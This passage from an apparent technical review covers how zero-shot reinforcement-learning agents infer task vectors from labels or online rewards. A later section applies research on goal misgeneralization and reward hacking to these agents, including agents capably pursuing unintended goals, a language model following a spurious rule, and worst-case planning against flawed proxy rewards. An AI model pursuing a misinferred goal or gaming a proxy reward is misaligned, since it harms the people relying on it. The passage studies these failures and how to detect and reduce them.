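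BLS does not make up for missing labels. In the earlier example where state 0 was labeled 1, state 1 was labeled 0, and no other state had a label, the soft-margin loss becomes φ(1)ᵀz − φ(0)ᵀz, which is lowest when z points halfway between states 6 and 7. Least squares pointed z to state 7, so BLS moves it even farther from the goal. Repeated labels within a group also still affect the result. In the earlier example where state 1 appeared ten times and every other state once, BLS still sends the agent to state 7.

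Both methods also require choices that least squares doesn't. A wide range of thresholds seems to work. On DeepMind Control with TD-JEPA features, BLS improved the average return for every cutoff from the top 1% to the top 50%. The weight λ needs more careful tuning. Small values worked best for sparse rewards and large ones for dense rewards, and Tu and colleagues used a different value for each feature type on OGBench. For FB, λ was 0.3 with joint readings and 20 with camera images. A user with a new kind of agent would have to find a suitable λ by testing values on tasks with known rewards. ZOL needs several such settings and a sample of starting states.

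BLS takes less than a second on OGBench and 1.4 seconds on the humanoid, but the simpler formulas are still in use. Wang and colleagues, whose humanoid controller appeared in the same month as BLS, compute z as the plain FB average.

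## Inferring the task while acting

A better formula for z cannot help if none of the labeled states is rewarded, or if nobody can label stored states. The agent then has to learn about the reward by acting. Rupf and colleagues presented OpTI-BFM, a method for this setting, at ICLR 2026. The agent starts without labels, receives a reward after every step and revises its task vector z as it acts. Its features and policies stay fixed, so it only has to learn the d numbers in z.

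### An ellipsoid of plausible tasks

At every time step, OpTI-BFM does the following:

1. Compute a regularized least-squares estimate from all rewards so far, ẑ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ)rᵢ, where V = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ.
2. Treat every vector z with (z − ẑ)ᵀV(z − ẑ) ≤ β² as a plausible task. These vectors fill an ellipsoid around ẑ.
3. Find the policy with the highest return under the most favorable plausible task.
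4. Take one action with that policy, observe the reward and start again.

The λI term comes from the penalty on the length of z. V grows in the directions of feature space that the agent has visited, which narrows the ellipsoid in those directions. The number β sets the ellipsoid's overall size.

The search in step 3 seems to involve both a policy and a task, but the best task for a given policy has a closed formula. The agent therefore only has to maximize

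ψ(s, z)ᵀẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀV⁻¹ψ(s, z)),

where ψ(s, z) denotes the successor features of π_z from the current state. The left term is the estimated return. The right term is a bonus for policies that would spend their time in directions the agent knows little about. Because ψ is a neural network, Rupf and colleagues approximate the maximum by drawing 128 candidates from a somewhat larger ellipsoid and keeping the best one. A step takes 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 for running the policy alone.

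A variant based on Thompson sampling skips the search. It draws z from a normal distribution with mean ẑ and covariance V⁻¹, and follows π_z. The agent thus tries each task vector roughly in proportion to how plausible it is given the rewards so far.

On the ring of eight states, let the true reward be cos(2πs/8), which is in the span and peaks at state 0. Suppose the agent has spent ten steps in state 2 and received a reward of 0 each time. With λ = 1, V has diagonal entries 1 and 11. The plausible values of the sine weight lie within 0.30β of zero, and those of the cosine weight lie within β. The estimate is still ẑ = 0, so only the bonus distinguishes the policies. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bonuses are as follows.

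| Policy from state 2 | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Stay in state 2 | 3.0 |
| Go to state 1 or 3 and stay | 7.4 |
| Go to state 0 or 4 and stay | 9.7 |

The agent starts toward state 0 or state 4 without knowing which is better. If it goes right, it receives −0.71 in state 3, and the estimate becomes (0.32, −0.03). Continuing to state 4 now scores 5.0 and walking back to state 0 scores 10.0, so the agent turns around after one bad step.

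### What the regret bound assumes

Rupf and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the return of the policy for the correct task vector minus the return the agent earned, summed over episodes. They prove that the expected regret after n episodes is at most of order d√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per episode.

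The proof needs four assumptions:

- The successor features are exact, and each π_z is optimal for its own z.
- The reward is in the span of the features, apart from independent noise that averages zero.
- The agent finds the exact maximum of the score.
- The features and the true task vector have bounded length.

It also covers only a version that keeps z constant within each episode. In experiments, a version that revised z at every step improved faster, although both eventually performed equally well.

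The argument comes from linear bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose expected return is a weighted sum of known features. Here the options are task vectors, and the expected return of an option is ψᵀz_r, where z_r is the correct vector. A standard bandit algorithm would learn only from the total return of each episode, but OpTI-BFM also uses the reward from each step, so an episode of 1,000 steps gives it 1,000 equations for z_r instead of one.

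### Five episodes instead of 50,000 labels

Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM on 50-feature FB agents controlling a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped, with four tasks for each. On all 12 tasks, it took at most five episodes (5,000 steps) to match the least-squares agent, which had 50,000 labels. The Thompson variant was clearly slower on the cheetah.

To test whether OpTI-BFM performs well because of the data it collects or because of how it acts, one experiment used ordinary least squares to fit a task vector to the first n states each method visited. States from OpTI-BFM gave better vectors than states from policies with random z, and tended to give better vectors than states from an exploration method that ignores the reward.

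However, each of the 5,000 steps needs a reward, and labeling them at five seconds each would still take a person about seven hours. Rupf and colleagues therefore tried a version that collects a reward label only when the new state would shrink the ellipsoid by more than a set amount. On the easier tasks, it reached the same performance with less than a tenth as many labels. The agent spent more time acting, though, because it needed more episodes to collect the same number of labels.

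Sparse rewards are harder to find. In a medium-sized OGBench maze, OpTI-BFM explored the whole maze before exploiting the reward it had found, and nearly matched the fully informed agent's performance within a few episodes. Rupf and colleagues had made the task easier by enlarging the goal to a whole maze cell. They also let the episode continue after the agent reached the goal, so it could collect a reward of 1 at every step there.

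**Rewards that change.** An agent that keeps learning can in principle adapt when the user changes the task. Rupf and colleagues tested this with a walker whose target speed stayed constant for 10,000 steps and then gradually rose or fell. The standard method adapted poorly because old rewards still counted fully in the estimate. They solved this by multiplying each observation's weight by a factor ρ below 1 at every later step. With ρ = 0.999, for example, the estimate would depend mainly on the last thousand or so steps. If ρ is too small, old observations lose weight so quickly that the ellipsoid never becomes narrow, and the agent can settle on poor behavior.

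### A confident estimate of the wrong reward

If the reward is outside the span, no z is correct, and the ellipsoid can shrink around a vector that selects a poor policy. Suppose state 0 on the ring has a reward of 1, state 4 has a reward of 0.5 and the other states have none. The agent has spent 99 steps in state 4. With λ = 1, its estimate is (−0.495, 0), and the predicted reward for state 0 is −0.495, give or take 0.1β. The agent has never visited state 0, but the two states have opposite feature vectors, so each reward in state 4 lowers the predicted reward for state 0. With β = 1, the agent still explores the states on either side of state 4, finds no reward and returns. From then on, it loses half of the possible reward at every step. Plain least squares with one label per state gives z = (0.125, 0), which sends the agent to state 0.

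OpTI-BFM can also succeed where least squares fails, as it does with goals at states 0 and 2. An agent that starts in state 1 without labels and uses OpTI-BFM with β = 1 soon finds one of the goals. After about ten visits to the neighboring states, it stays at that goal permanently. It succeeds because most of its data come from the goal and nearby states, so the fit is accurate there.

The agent does worse on this second task when it starts with more labels. Rupf and colleagues suggest starting OpTI-BFM from labeled states when some are available. With 100 labels for each of the eight states, the initial estimate is (0.25, 0.25), and the ellipsoid extends only 0.05β in every direction. The agent goes to state 1 and repeatedly receives zero reward, which shortens ẑ without changing its direction. The agent therefore leaves only when the bonus for other states outweighs what remains of the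 estimate. The table shows how long the agent waits for the three values of β that Rupf and colleagues tried.

| β | Steps without reward before the agent leaves state 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,950 |
| 0.1 | about 14,600 |
| 0.001 | about 1.2 million |

Rupf and colleagues used ideas from work on misspecified linear bandits, whose payoffs are only approximately linear, to extend their bound to rewards that differ from φ(s)ᵀz_r by up to ζ. The extended bound contains a term of order ζnd, which grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss per episode approaches zero. To keep z_r inside the ellipsoid, β would have to grow roughly as ζ√t over t steps, and the ellipsoid would then never become much narrower than the mismatch. In practice, Rupf and colleagues keep β constant, which allows the ellipsoid to shrink as though the reward were in the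 span.

The bound also measures regret against the least-squares policy, π for z_r. With goals at 0 and 2, an agent could therefore have zero regret while earning no reward.

An experiment with the cheetah suggests that moderate mismatches between the reward and the features do little harm. Rupf and colleagues split each reward into its projection onto the features and the remainder, then scaled the remainder up or down. When the remainder was far larger than in the original rewards, OpTI-BFM seemed to lose somewhat more performance than the agent with 50,000 labels on some tasks, although the results were noisy. Rupf and colleagues point out that their method relies on the reward being linear in the features both to choose where to go and to interpret what it finds there.

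### Learning from the return instead of the reconstruction

Projection error has less effect when a method evaluates a task vector by the rewards the vector's policy earns. Sikchi and colleagues proposed two such methods in 2025. Both start from the least-squares vector ẑ and change only the task vector z.

**ReLA** (residual latent adaptation) learns how far the agent's predicted values are off. The true value of a policy splits exactly into two parts:

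Q for the true reward = ψᵀẑ + Q for the residual reward r(s) − φ(s)ᵀẑ.

The pretrained agent supplies ψᵀẑ. A small network, the residual critic, learns a correction to it from the rewards and transitions the agent collects. ReLA then moves z by gradient steps toward policies with a higher sum of the two. In the task with goals at 0 and 2, the agent predicts a return of 3.5 for staying in state 1 and 2.5 for going to state 0. The exact corrections are −3.5 and +7.5, which give the true returns of 0 and 10.

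**LoLA** (lookahead latent adaptation) adapts z without learning a critic. It draws several vectors from a normal distribution around the current z, runs each policy for 50 to 250 steps from the same state, and moves the center of the distribution toward the vectors with above-average returns. The agent's prediction, ψᵀẑ, replaces the rewards after the last step. Sikchi and colleagues used a discount of 0.98, which gives this prediction a weight of only 0.13 after 100 steps and 0.006 after 250, so the estimated returns depend mostly on real rewards. But LoLA has to return the agent repeatedly to exactly the same state, which is possible in a simulator but generally not with a physical robot.

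Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on four kinds of pretrained agents. Returns rose by 10 to 30% on DeepMind Control and by 40 to 50% on the HumEnv humanoid over a few hundred episodes. LoLA needed only 20 episodes to gain about 10% on DeepMind Control and 40% on HumEnv. Updating all the weights of the policy network instead of z caused much larger initial drops in performance, and on the humanoid it destroyed the pretrained behavior within a few steps.

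LoLA improved steadily, but ReLA often got worse before it got better, mainly in the point-mass maze. ReLA's critic learns only from recent experience, which may differ considerably from the agent's training data. Sikchi and colleagues also found that both methods were considerably slower when they started from a random z instead of ẑ.

This matters for the comparison in which OpTI-BFM learned faster than LoLA. Rupf and colleagues ran LoLA without a least-squares vector to start from and without simulator resets, because their setting allows neither. The result shows that using the linear structure helps when the agent has no labels, not that OpTI-BFM would beat LoLA under the conditions for which Sikchi and colleagues designed LoLA.

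### Twenty episodes with sparse rewards

The gains did not carry over when Tu and colleagues gave each method 20 episodes on sparse OGBench tasks. The table lists their averages by feature type.

| Features | Least squares | ReLA | LoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 10.2% | 12.8% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FB | 40.8% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 12.8% | 32.0% |
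| Average | 28.7% | 20.8% | 27.7% |

The type of reward is the most likely reason for LoLA's lack of progress. When a cheetah is rewarded for its speed at every step, nearly any change to z changes the return, and LoLA can use those changes to find a better direction. In a maze where only reaching the goal is rewarded, if every policy in a group misses the goal, they all have a return of 0. The only remaining differences come from ψᵀẑ, which depends on the same reconstructed reward as before. LoLA then gets little signal to move away from the least-squares vector, which would explain why its average is so close to that of least squares.

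With TD-JEPA features, ReLA's success rate in a large maze fell to 0.0%, although the starting vector reached the goal in 50.7% of trials and must have produced some rewards. This looks like the early drop that Sikchi and colleagues observed, but their agents had up to 300 episodes to recover, whereas Tu and colleagues stopped after 20. ReLA did better where the critic had something useful to learn early on, raising success on the button puzzle from 5.7% to 15.3% with FB features.

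Differences in setup could also have contributed. Sikchi and colleagues chose the settings that worked best for each type of agent, while Tu and colleagues do not report their settings for either method or say whether LoLA could reset the simulator. The comparison is therefore good evidence that 20 episodes are too few for these methods on sparse tasks, but weak evidence about what they could achieve with more episodes and careful tuning. Tu and colleagues did not include OpTI-BFM, whose bonus encourages the agent to search before it has found any reward.

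### Exploring beyond the features

OpTI-BFM explores only differences that its features can represent. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* shows this with a nearly identical rule, USF-UCB, in a grid of 81 cells. In one version, nine features indicate which 3 × 3 block the agent is in. Once the agent enters a block, its uncertainty about the whole block falls, so it has no incentive to explore the corners. It would find a goal in one of those corners only by chance.

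The paper presents this as both a limitation and an advantage, since an agent whose features ignore speed would gain nothing from trying different speeds. According to the paper, the method fails if the features don't encode the reward. For ten random rewards within the span of the features, observed with noise, the agent could follow the optimal policy after 100 to 150 steps. Labeling every cell would have taken 81 labels, so acting had no advantage in this small environment.

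Alternatively, an agent can be trained to explore as a separate objective. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* combines zero-shot agents with meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. Its agent, MetaBFM, has an adjustable setting α. At α = 1 it seeks states it has not yet visited during the current trial, and at α = 0 it pursues the task vector it has inferred with OpTI-BFM's method. In a small grid with sparse rewards, agents that explored in the early episodes and then lowered α obtained better estimates and higher returns than agents that kept α at 0 throughout.

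MetaBFM also had to find goals in a quarter of a plane where training had never placed any. It had trained on trials of three episodes, but its estimate of the task was still improving after more than 20. But better exploration did not make up for missing skills, and the agent failed on five robot-arm tasks held out from training. Online inference worked, and continued to improve over the trial, when the new task was only to move the gripper to a hidden point that the agent had already visited while exploring.

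### The price of learning by acting

A poor least-squares vector does no harm until someone runs the policy, so a user can first compare several vectors or collect more labels. An agent that infers the task while acting learns that an action is bad by taking it. On the ring, the step to state 3 lost the agent 0.71 but gave it the information it needed. If that state had held a hazard with a reward of −100, the agent would have been just as likely to step there, because the bonuses for going left and right were equal.

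The optimistic rule creates this risk because it judges an unfamiliar policy by the best reward that is still plausible and ignores the worst. The regret bound offers little protection, because it limits the expected total loss over many episodes, not the damage from any one action. It also assumes that every episode starts afresh, but a robot that falls down the stairs may be too damaged to start another.

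Reversing the sign of the bonus would make the agent cautious but could also prevent it from learning. After ten steps without reward in state 2, staying there would score −3.0 and walking to state 0 would score −9.7. The agent would stay in state 2 indefinitely, two steps from the best state on the ring.

An agent that starts with existing labels needs to explore less. Rupf and colleagues found on the cheetah that even a modest number of labels improves the first episodes considerably. The labels would have to cover the hazards as well as the goals. If the features don't clearly separate a hazard from its surroundings, as with the sine and cosine, harmless experience nearby can also make the agent confident that the hazard is safe.

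## How goal misspecification returns at the inference step

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agents had learned to go right, and the trained network had no goal input that could be used to redirect them.

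A zero-shot agent trains on random rewards, which favor no particular task, and receives its task as an input vector z only afterwards. This should prevent failures like the one in CoinRun. But a formula computes z from a limited set of labels or another prompt, and every such formula has biases, so the agent can still pursue a goal the user didn't mean. Least squares, for example, allows a large error in one rare state to avoid small errors in many common ones.

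### Where the goal can change

The goal can change at three points between the user's wishes and the agent's movements:

- **The labeling gap** lies between what the user wants and the labels. Suppose the user wants the ring agent in state 0 and labels all eight states for that goal, but forgets that state 6 holds a hazard. An agent in state 5 takes the short way, through state 6. If the hazard costs 10, the true return is −1.9, compared with 6.6 for the long way round.
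- **The inference gap** lies between the labels and z. With goals at states 0 and 2, every label is correct, but the vector points to state 1.
- **The execution gap** lies between z and what the policy π_z does. The vector may describe the task correctly while the policy is too weak to carry it out, or the controls may have changed since training.

The labeling gap also affects users who write a program instead of labels. Swaminathan and colleagues intended a simulated humanoid to cross on its feet in their shutter task, but one of the baseline searches found a solution in which the robot crawled through on its torso.

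Errors at different points can cancel out. With the ring agent's controls swapped, a vector pointing away from the goal earned more reward than the correct one. Correcting one error can therefore make the behavior worse if another remains.

### Which definitions apply

No published study appears to apply the standard definitions of goal failures to task vectors, so the matches in this table are an interpretation.

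| Source of the error | Closest category |
|---|---|
| Labels omit something the user cares about | Goal misspecification |
| The features cannot express correct labels | Goal misspecification, introduced by the formula |
| Several vectors fit correct labels, and the formula picks a wrong one | Goal misgeneralization |
| The policy is weak or the controls have changed | Incompetence |
| Training has tied z to the wrong property of the world | Goal misgeneralization |

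*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines goal misspecification as a training objective that does not accurately capture what people intend. A zero-shot agent has no task objective in training, so the natural equivalent is the objective it receives at test time. Incomplete labels clearly count as misspecification. The features' limits also count if the objective is φ(s)ᵀz, which π_z is trained to maximize given only z, but not if the objective is the user's labels, which are correct in this case.

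To identify goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it optimizes some reward, or that it is a "device" following a fixed rule without optimizing anything. Earning little reward after a change in the environment counts as goal misgeneralization only if the first explanation fits better on average.

On the ring, suppose the optimizing explanation gives equal probability to each of the eight single goals, and the device explanation gives equal probability to each of the 6,561 deterministic policies. With goals at 0 and 2, an agent that starts in state 4 walks to state 1 and stays. This path has a probability of 1/8 under the optimizing explanation. Its probability under the device explanation is 1/81, because it reveals the agent's action in four states. An agent that starts in state 1 stays there and looks the same as an agent that is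 stuck. Its path is more probable under the device explanation (1/3) than under the optimizing explanation (1/8). From the other seven states, the optimizing explanation fits better.

The behavior is thus goal-directed, but it doesn't meet the rest of the definition, because the ring has not changed since training and the agent never trained on a reward that expressed the user's goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a broader definition that covers any learning system. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it received correct feedback and is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning or a better prompt would make it succeed, but its behavior fits some other goal. They trace such failures to cases where two settings of a model's parameters both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

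This describes task inference from too few labels, if we treat the labeled states as the training data and z as the parameters. In the earlier example with a single label at state 1, the correct vector and the shorter one that the formula picks both fit the label exactly. The agent stops at state 1, although it was capable of the task, because the correct vector would have taken it to state 0.

Shah and colleagues describe a very similar case. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model asks the user for each unknown value. Every example had two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, the model asked "What's 6?" The examples were correct, but they also fit the rule of always asking at least one question.

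Most execution failures are incompetence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that got stuck near the top of its map when they flipped its view upside down, and they exclude such cases from goal misgeneralization. But the policy may instead have learned a proxy. Suppose the lamp on the ring is on exactly when the agent is at the switch in state 6 in all the training data. The features may then encode the agent's position instead of the lamp. A vector computed for "lamp on" would still send the agent to state 6 after someone moved the switch. Random rewards would not prevent this CoinRun-like failure, because they all combine the same features.

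### Weak agents or wrong goals

Much of the evidence on failed task inference does not show an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal. Tu and colleagues report success rates and returns, but not what the failing agents did instead. In their humanoid pose test, the least-squares agent rarely succeeded, yet it held the target pose 45.5% of the time on average, compared with 68.1% for B(g). Many of the failures may therefore have been near misses. Nakshbandi also describes a weak signal rather than a wrong goal, attributing the weaker results of dense features to a reconstructed reward too diffuse to guide the policy well.

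The distinction affects how much harm a failure can do. Shah and colleagues tested an existing agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they swapped in an expert that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated a large negative reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that a capable agent with a wrong objective can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can do harm only by accident.

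In the maze test by Tu and colleagues, agents with 500 features usually failed with least squares but usually succeeded with BLS, which is some evidence that they met the capability condition of Shah and colleagues. To find out whether the agents also pursued another goal, a researcher could record where the failing agents settled and check whether the reconstructed reward peaked there. No one seems to have published such a measurement.

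Better agents would not remove the problem, even if most failures today come from weak agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, improving its model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. On the ring with goals at 0 and 2, an agent that starts in state 0 and is too weak to move earns 10, while an exact agent walks to state 1 and earns 0. Better-trained policies would therefore make some harmless errors in z harmful.

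### Reading the goal before the agent moves

A stronger reason for optimism is that anyone with the features and z can compute the reconstructed reward φ(s)ᵀz before the agent acts. For 10,000 stored states and 50 features, this takes half a million multiplications. With goals at 0 and 2, the result shows that the state with the highest reconstructed reward is one the user labeled with a reward of 0.

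Finding out which goals an ordinary agent has learned to pursue takes much more work. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, or 27,600 episodes per agent. The agents' preferences were coherent, but Brown and Young could discover this only by watching the agents act. A single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

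The comparison is not entirely fair, because Brown and Young measured behavior and the reconstructed reward only predicts it. A weak policy may not follow the reward that z describes. Inspection has other limits too:

- It covers only the states that someone checks. With labels for states 0 and 1 only, the reconstructed reward peaks at state 7. If the stored states don't include state 7, or nobody looks at it, the error goes unnoticed.
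- It cannot show what the features leave out. The backward map of the G1 humanoid controller has no input for a door's position, so its reconstructed reward is the same whether the door is open or closed.
- It ranks states, not routes. In the example with the forgotten hazard, the highest-scoring state is state 0, as the user intended. The hazard has an unremarkable score of 0, and the agent walks through it on the way.

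Predicted visits from F could reveal the route, as could a trial run in a simulator like those of Swaminathan and colleagues. But FB's predicted visits can be badly wrong, and a simulator shows only the hazards built into it.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

The checks so far assume that the user can recognize a mistake. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent allow for mistakes it cannot detect, by treating the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. A designer chooses a reward because it produces good behavior in the situations the designer has in mind, so the reward is weak evidence of what the designer wants in other situations.

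If w is the intended reward and w̃ the stated one, the probability that the designer states w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · true return),

where the true return is what the behavior produced by w̃ would earn under w in the designer's own test environment. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for every possible intended reward. Two rewards that lead to the same behavior in the test environment remain about equally plausible, whichever one the designer wrote down.

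In the main example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. In a version of the experiment that closely resembles task inference, they drew 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target terrain, each with 50 features, and obtained the stated reward by linear regression. A robot that took this reward literally often drove into lava, while one that considered the other plausible rewards and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it.

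Suppose we add a third feature to the ring example that is 1 in state 6, where the hazard is, and 0 elsewhere, and the user labels every state except state 6. The labels then don't constrain this feature's weight. Least squares with a length penalty sets the weight to zero, so an agent in state 5 walks through the hazard. Under inverse reward design, a large negative weight fits the labels equally well, so a cautious agent takes the long way round. This would not work with only the sine and cosine features, because no combination of them singles out state 6.

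An agent's uncertainty about the reward affects its behavior only if its planning rule takes that uncertainty into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximizing expected reward over all plausible reward functions is the same as maximizing their average, which discards the uncertainty. Ollivier proved the equivalent result for zero-shot agents and noted that it no longer holds if the training loss also includes the variance over rewards, which standard training omits.

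With worst-case planning, the robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a large pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since a plausible reward can be low in absolute terms but still better than the alternatives. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several versions, including taking the worst case per state or per path, and comparing rewards with those of baseline features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more robust than taking it over a whole path, probably because their method approximates the range of plausible rewards with a limited sample.

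Nobody seems to have combined inverse reward design with a zero-shot agent, although the two would work well together. The most computationally demanding step in inverse reward design is finding the best behavior for each candidate reward, and a zero-shot agent already has a policy and predicted successor features for every z.

### Preparing for every correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also plans for the worst case, but defines the plausible rewards differently. It assumes that the true reward has a correlation of c with a proxy reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The agent must then do as well as possible under the worst reward that meets this condition.

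After rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the problem reduces to maximizing

c·p − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − p²),

where p is the average proxy reward the policy earns. The quantity χ² measures how much its visits differ from those of the reference policy. If the assumption about the correlation holds, the true improvement over the reference policy is at least as large as this expression.

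In the ring, the reconstructed reward is the proxy. If the reference policy visits all eight states equally often and c = 0.5, the best policy spends 25% of its time in the state where the reconstructed reward peaks, 21% in each neighbor, and progressively less in states farther away.

| Task | Standard agent, reward per step | Robust policy, reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Goals at 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.43 |
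| Goal at 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The robust policy performs much better when the reconstructed reward is misleading and much worse when it is not. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is similar in both cases (0.58 and 0.53), so the policy cannot distinguish them.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic response, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and the training of a language model. The method had better worst-case returns than ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. They also developed a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, a setting close to that of a zero-shot agent. This version did best when it had the right features, but lost its advantage when the true reward depended on features it had not trained with.

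The method doesn't limit how bad the worst-case reward can be in states the reference policy never visits, and Liu and colleagues excluded paths through such states when they calculated worst-case returns. They know of no principled way to choose c, and selected values from 0.3 to 0.9 by search. Task inference has an advantage here, because the labels allow a direct estimate of how well the reconstructed reward correlates with the labeled one. But the estimate would be too high with few labels, and it cannot reveal errors in the labels.

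Liu and colleagues train a new policy for each proxy. A standard FB agent could not maximize their robust objective, because it isn't a sum of rewards over states and the best policy divides its time among several states. Soft FB, the variant by Bagatella and colleagues, accepts objectives of this general kind, so it could in principle optimize the robust objective without further training. There seems to be no published test of this.

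### What caution would mean for a task vector

Existing work on robustness mostly addresses other risks. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extended successor features to changes in both rewards and dynamics. In a grid world with new combinations of the two, the agent had a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for a baseline. But the agent takes the reward weights as given, so the method does not protect against wrong weights. No published experiment appears to test whether any of the following precautions prevents a zero-shot agent from pursuing a wrong goal, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on the ring.

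After computing z, the user can check the states with the highest reconstructed reward and label any that are unlabeled. In the example with labels only for states 0 and 1, the user gives state 7 a label of 0. The new fit, z = (0.5, 0), points to state 0, so one extra label corrects the error. With goals at states 0 and 2, the check reveals that state 1 is wrong, but repeating its label never changes the direction of z. The user has to switch to another kind of prompt, such as the goal state B(0). In a large environment, the top states may be nearly identical, so it would be better to choose examples from several groups.

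Comparing the reconstructed reward with labels held out of the fit can reveal that there were too few labels. This check is less useful when the features cannot express the reward, because the fit on the ring is equally poor for the single goal, where the agent succeeds, and for the goals at 0 and 2, where it fails.

**Choosing z for the worst case.** Rupf and colleagues compute an ellipsoid of plausible task vectors and act on the most favorable one. A cautious agent could use the same ellipsoid but judge each destination by the lowest reward that any plausible vector gives it. The table shows where agents settle if the user labels only states 0 and 1, with a length penalty of λ = 0.1 and an ellipsoid size of β = 1.

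| Rule | Labels 1 and 0 | Labels 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | state 7 | state 6 |
| Most favorable vector | state 7 | state 6 |
| Least favorable vector | state 0 | state 5 |

With labels of 1 and 0, caution leads the agent to the right state because the labels give more information about state 0 than about state 7. If the user describes the same task with labels of 0 and −1, the cautious agent ends up farther from the goal than the other agents do. This is the reference-point problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe. This kind of caution also doesn't help with rewards outside the span. For example, with goals at states 0 and 2 and 100 labels per state, every vector in the ellipsoid points closest to state 1.

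Another option is to minimize regret, the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best policy's return. Because regret compares policies under the same reward, adding a constant to that reward doesn't change it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the lowest worst-case regret avoids the goal misgeneralization that can occur when training for the highest expected return. Regret-based training was also more robust in grid worlds, although it did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. These results concern the choice of training environments, and applying them to the choice of z would require new work.

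The system could abstain if the user rejects the highest-scoring state, or if plausible vectors send the agent to different places. The second rule would stop the agent with two labels, but not the one with goals at 0 and 2 and 100 labels per state. The policy cannot abstain by itself, since no vector of the usual length means "no task". The software around it has to withhold the vector and switch to a safe default, and a humanoid needs a working controller even to stand still.
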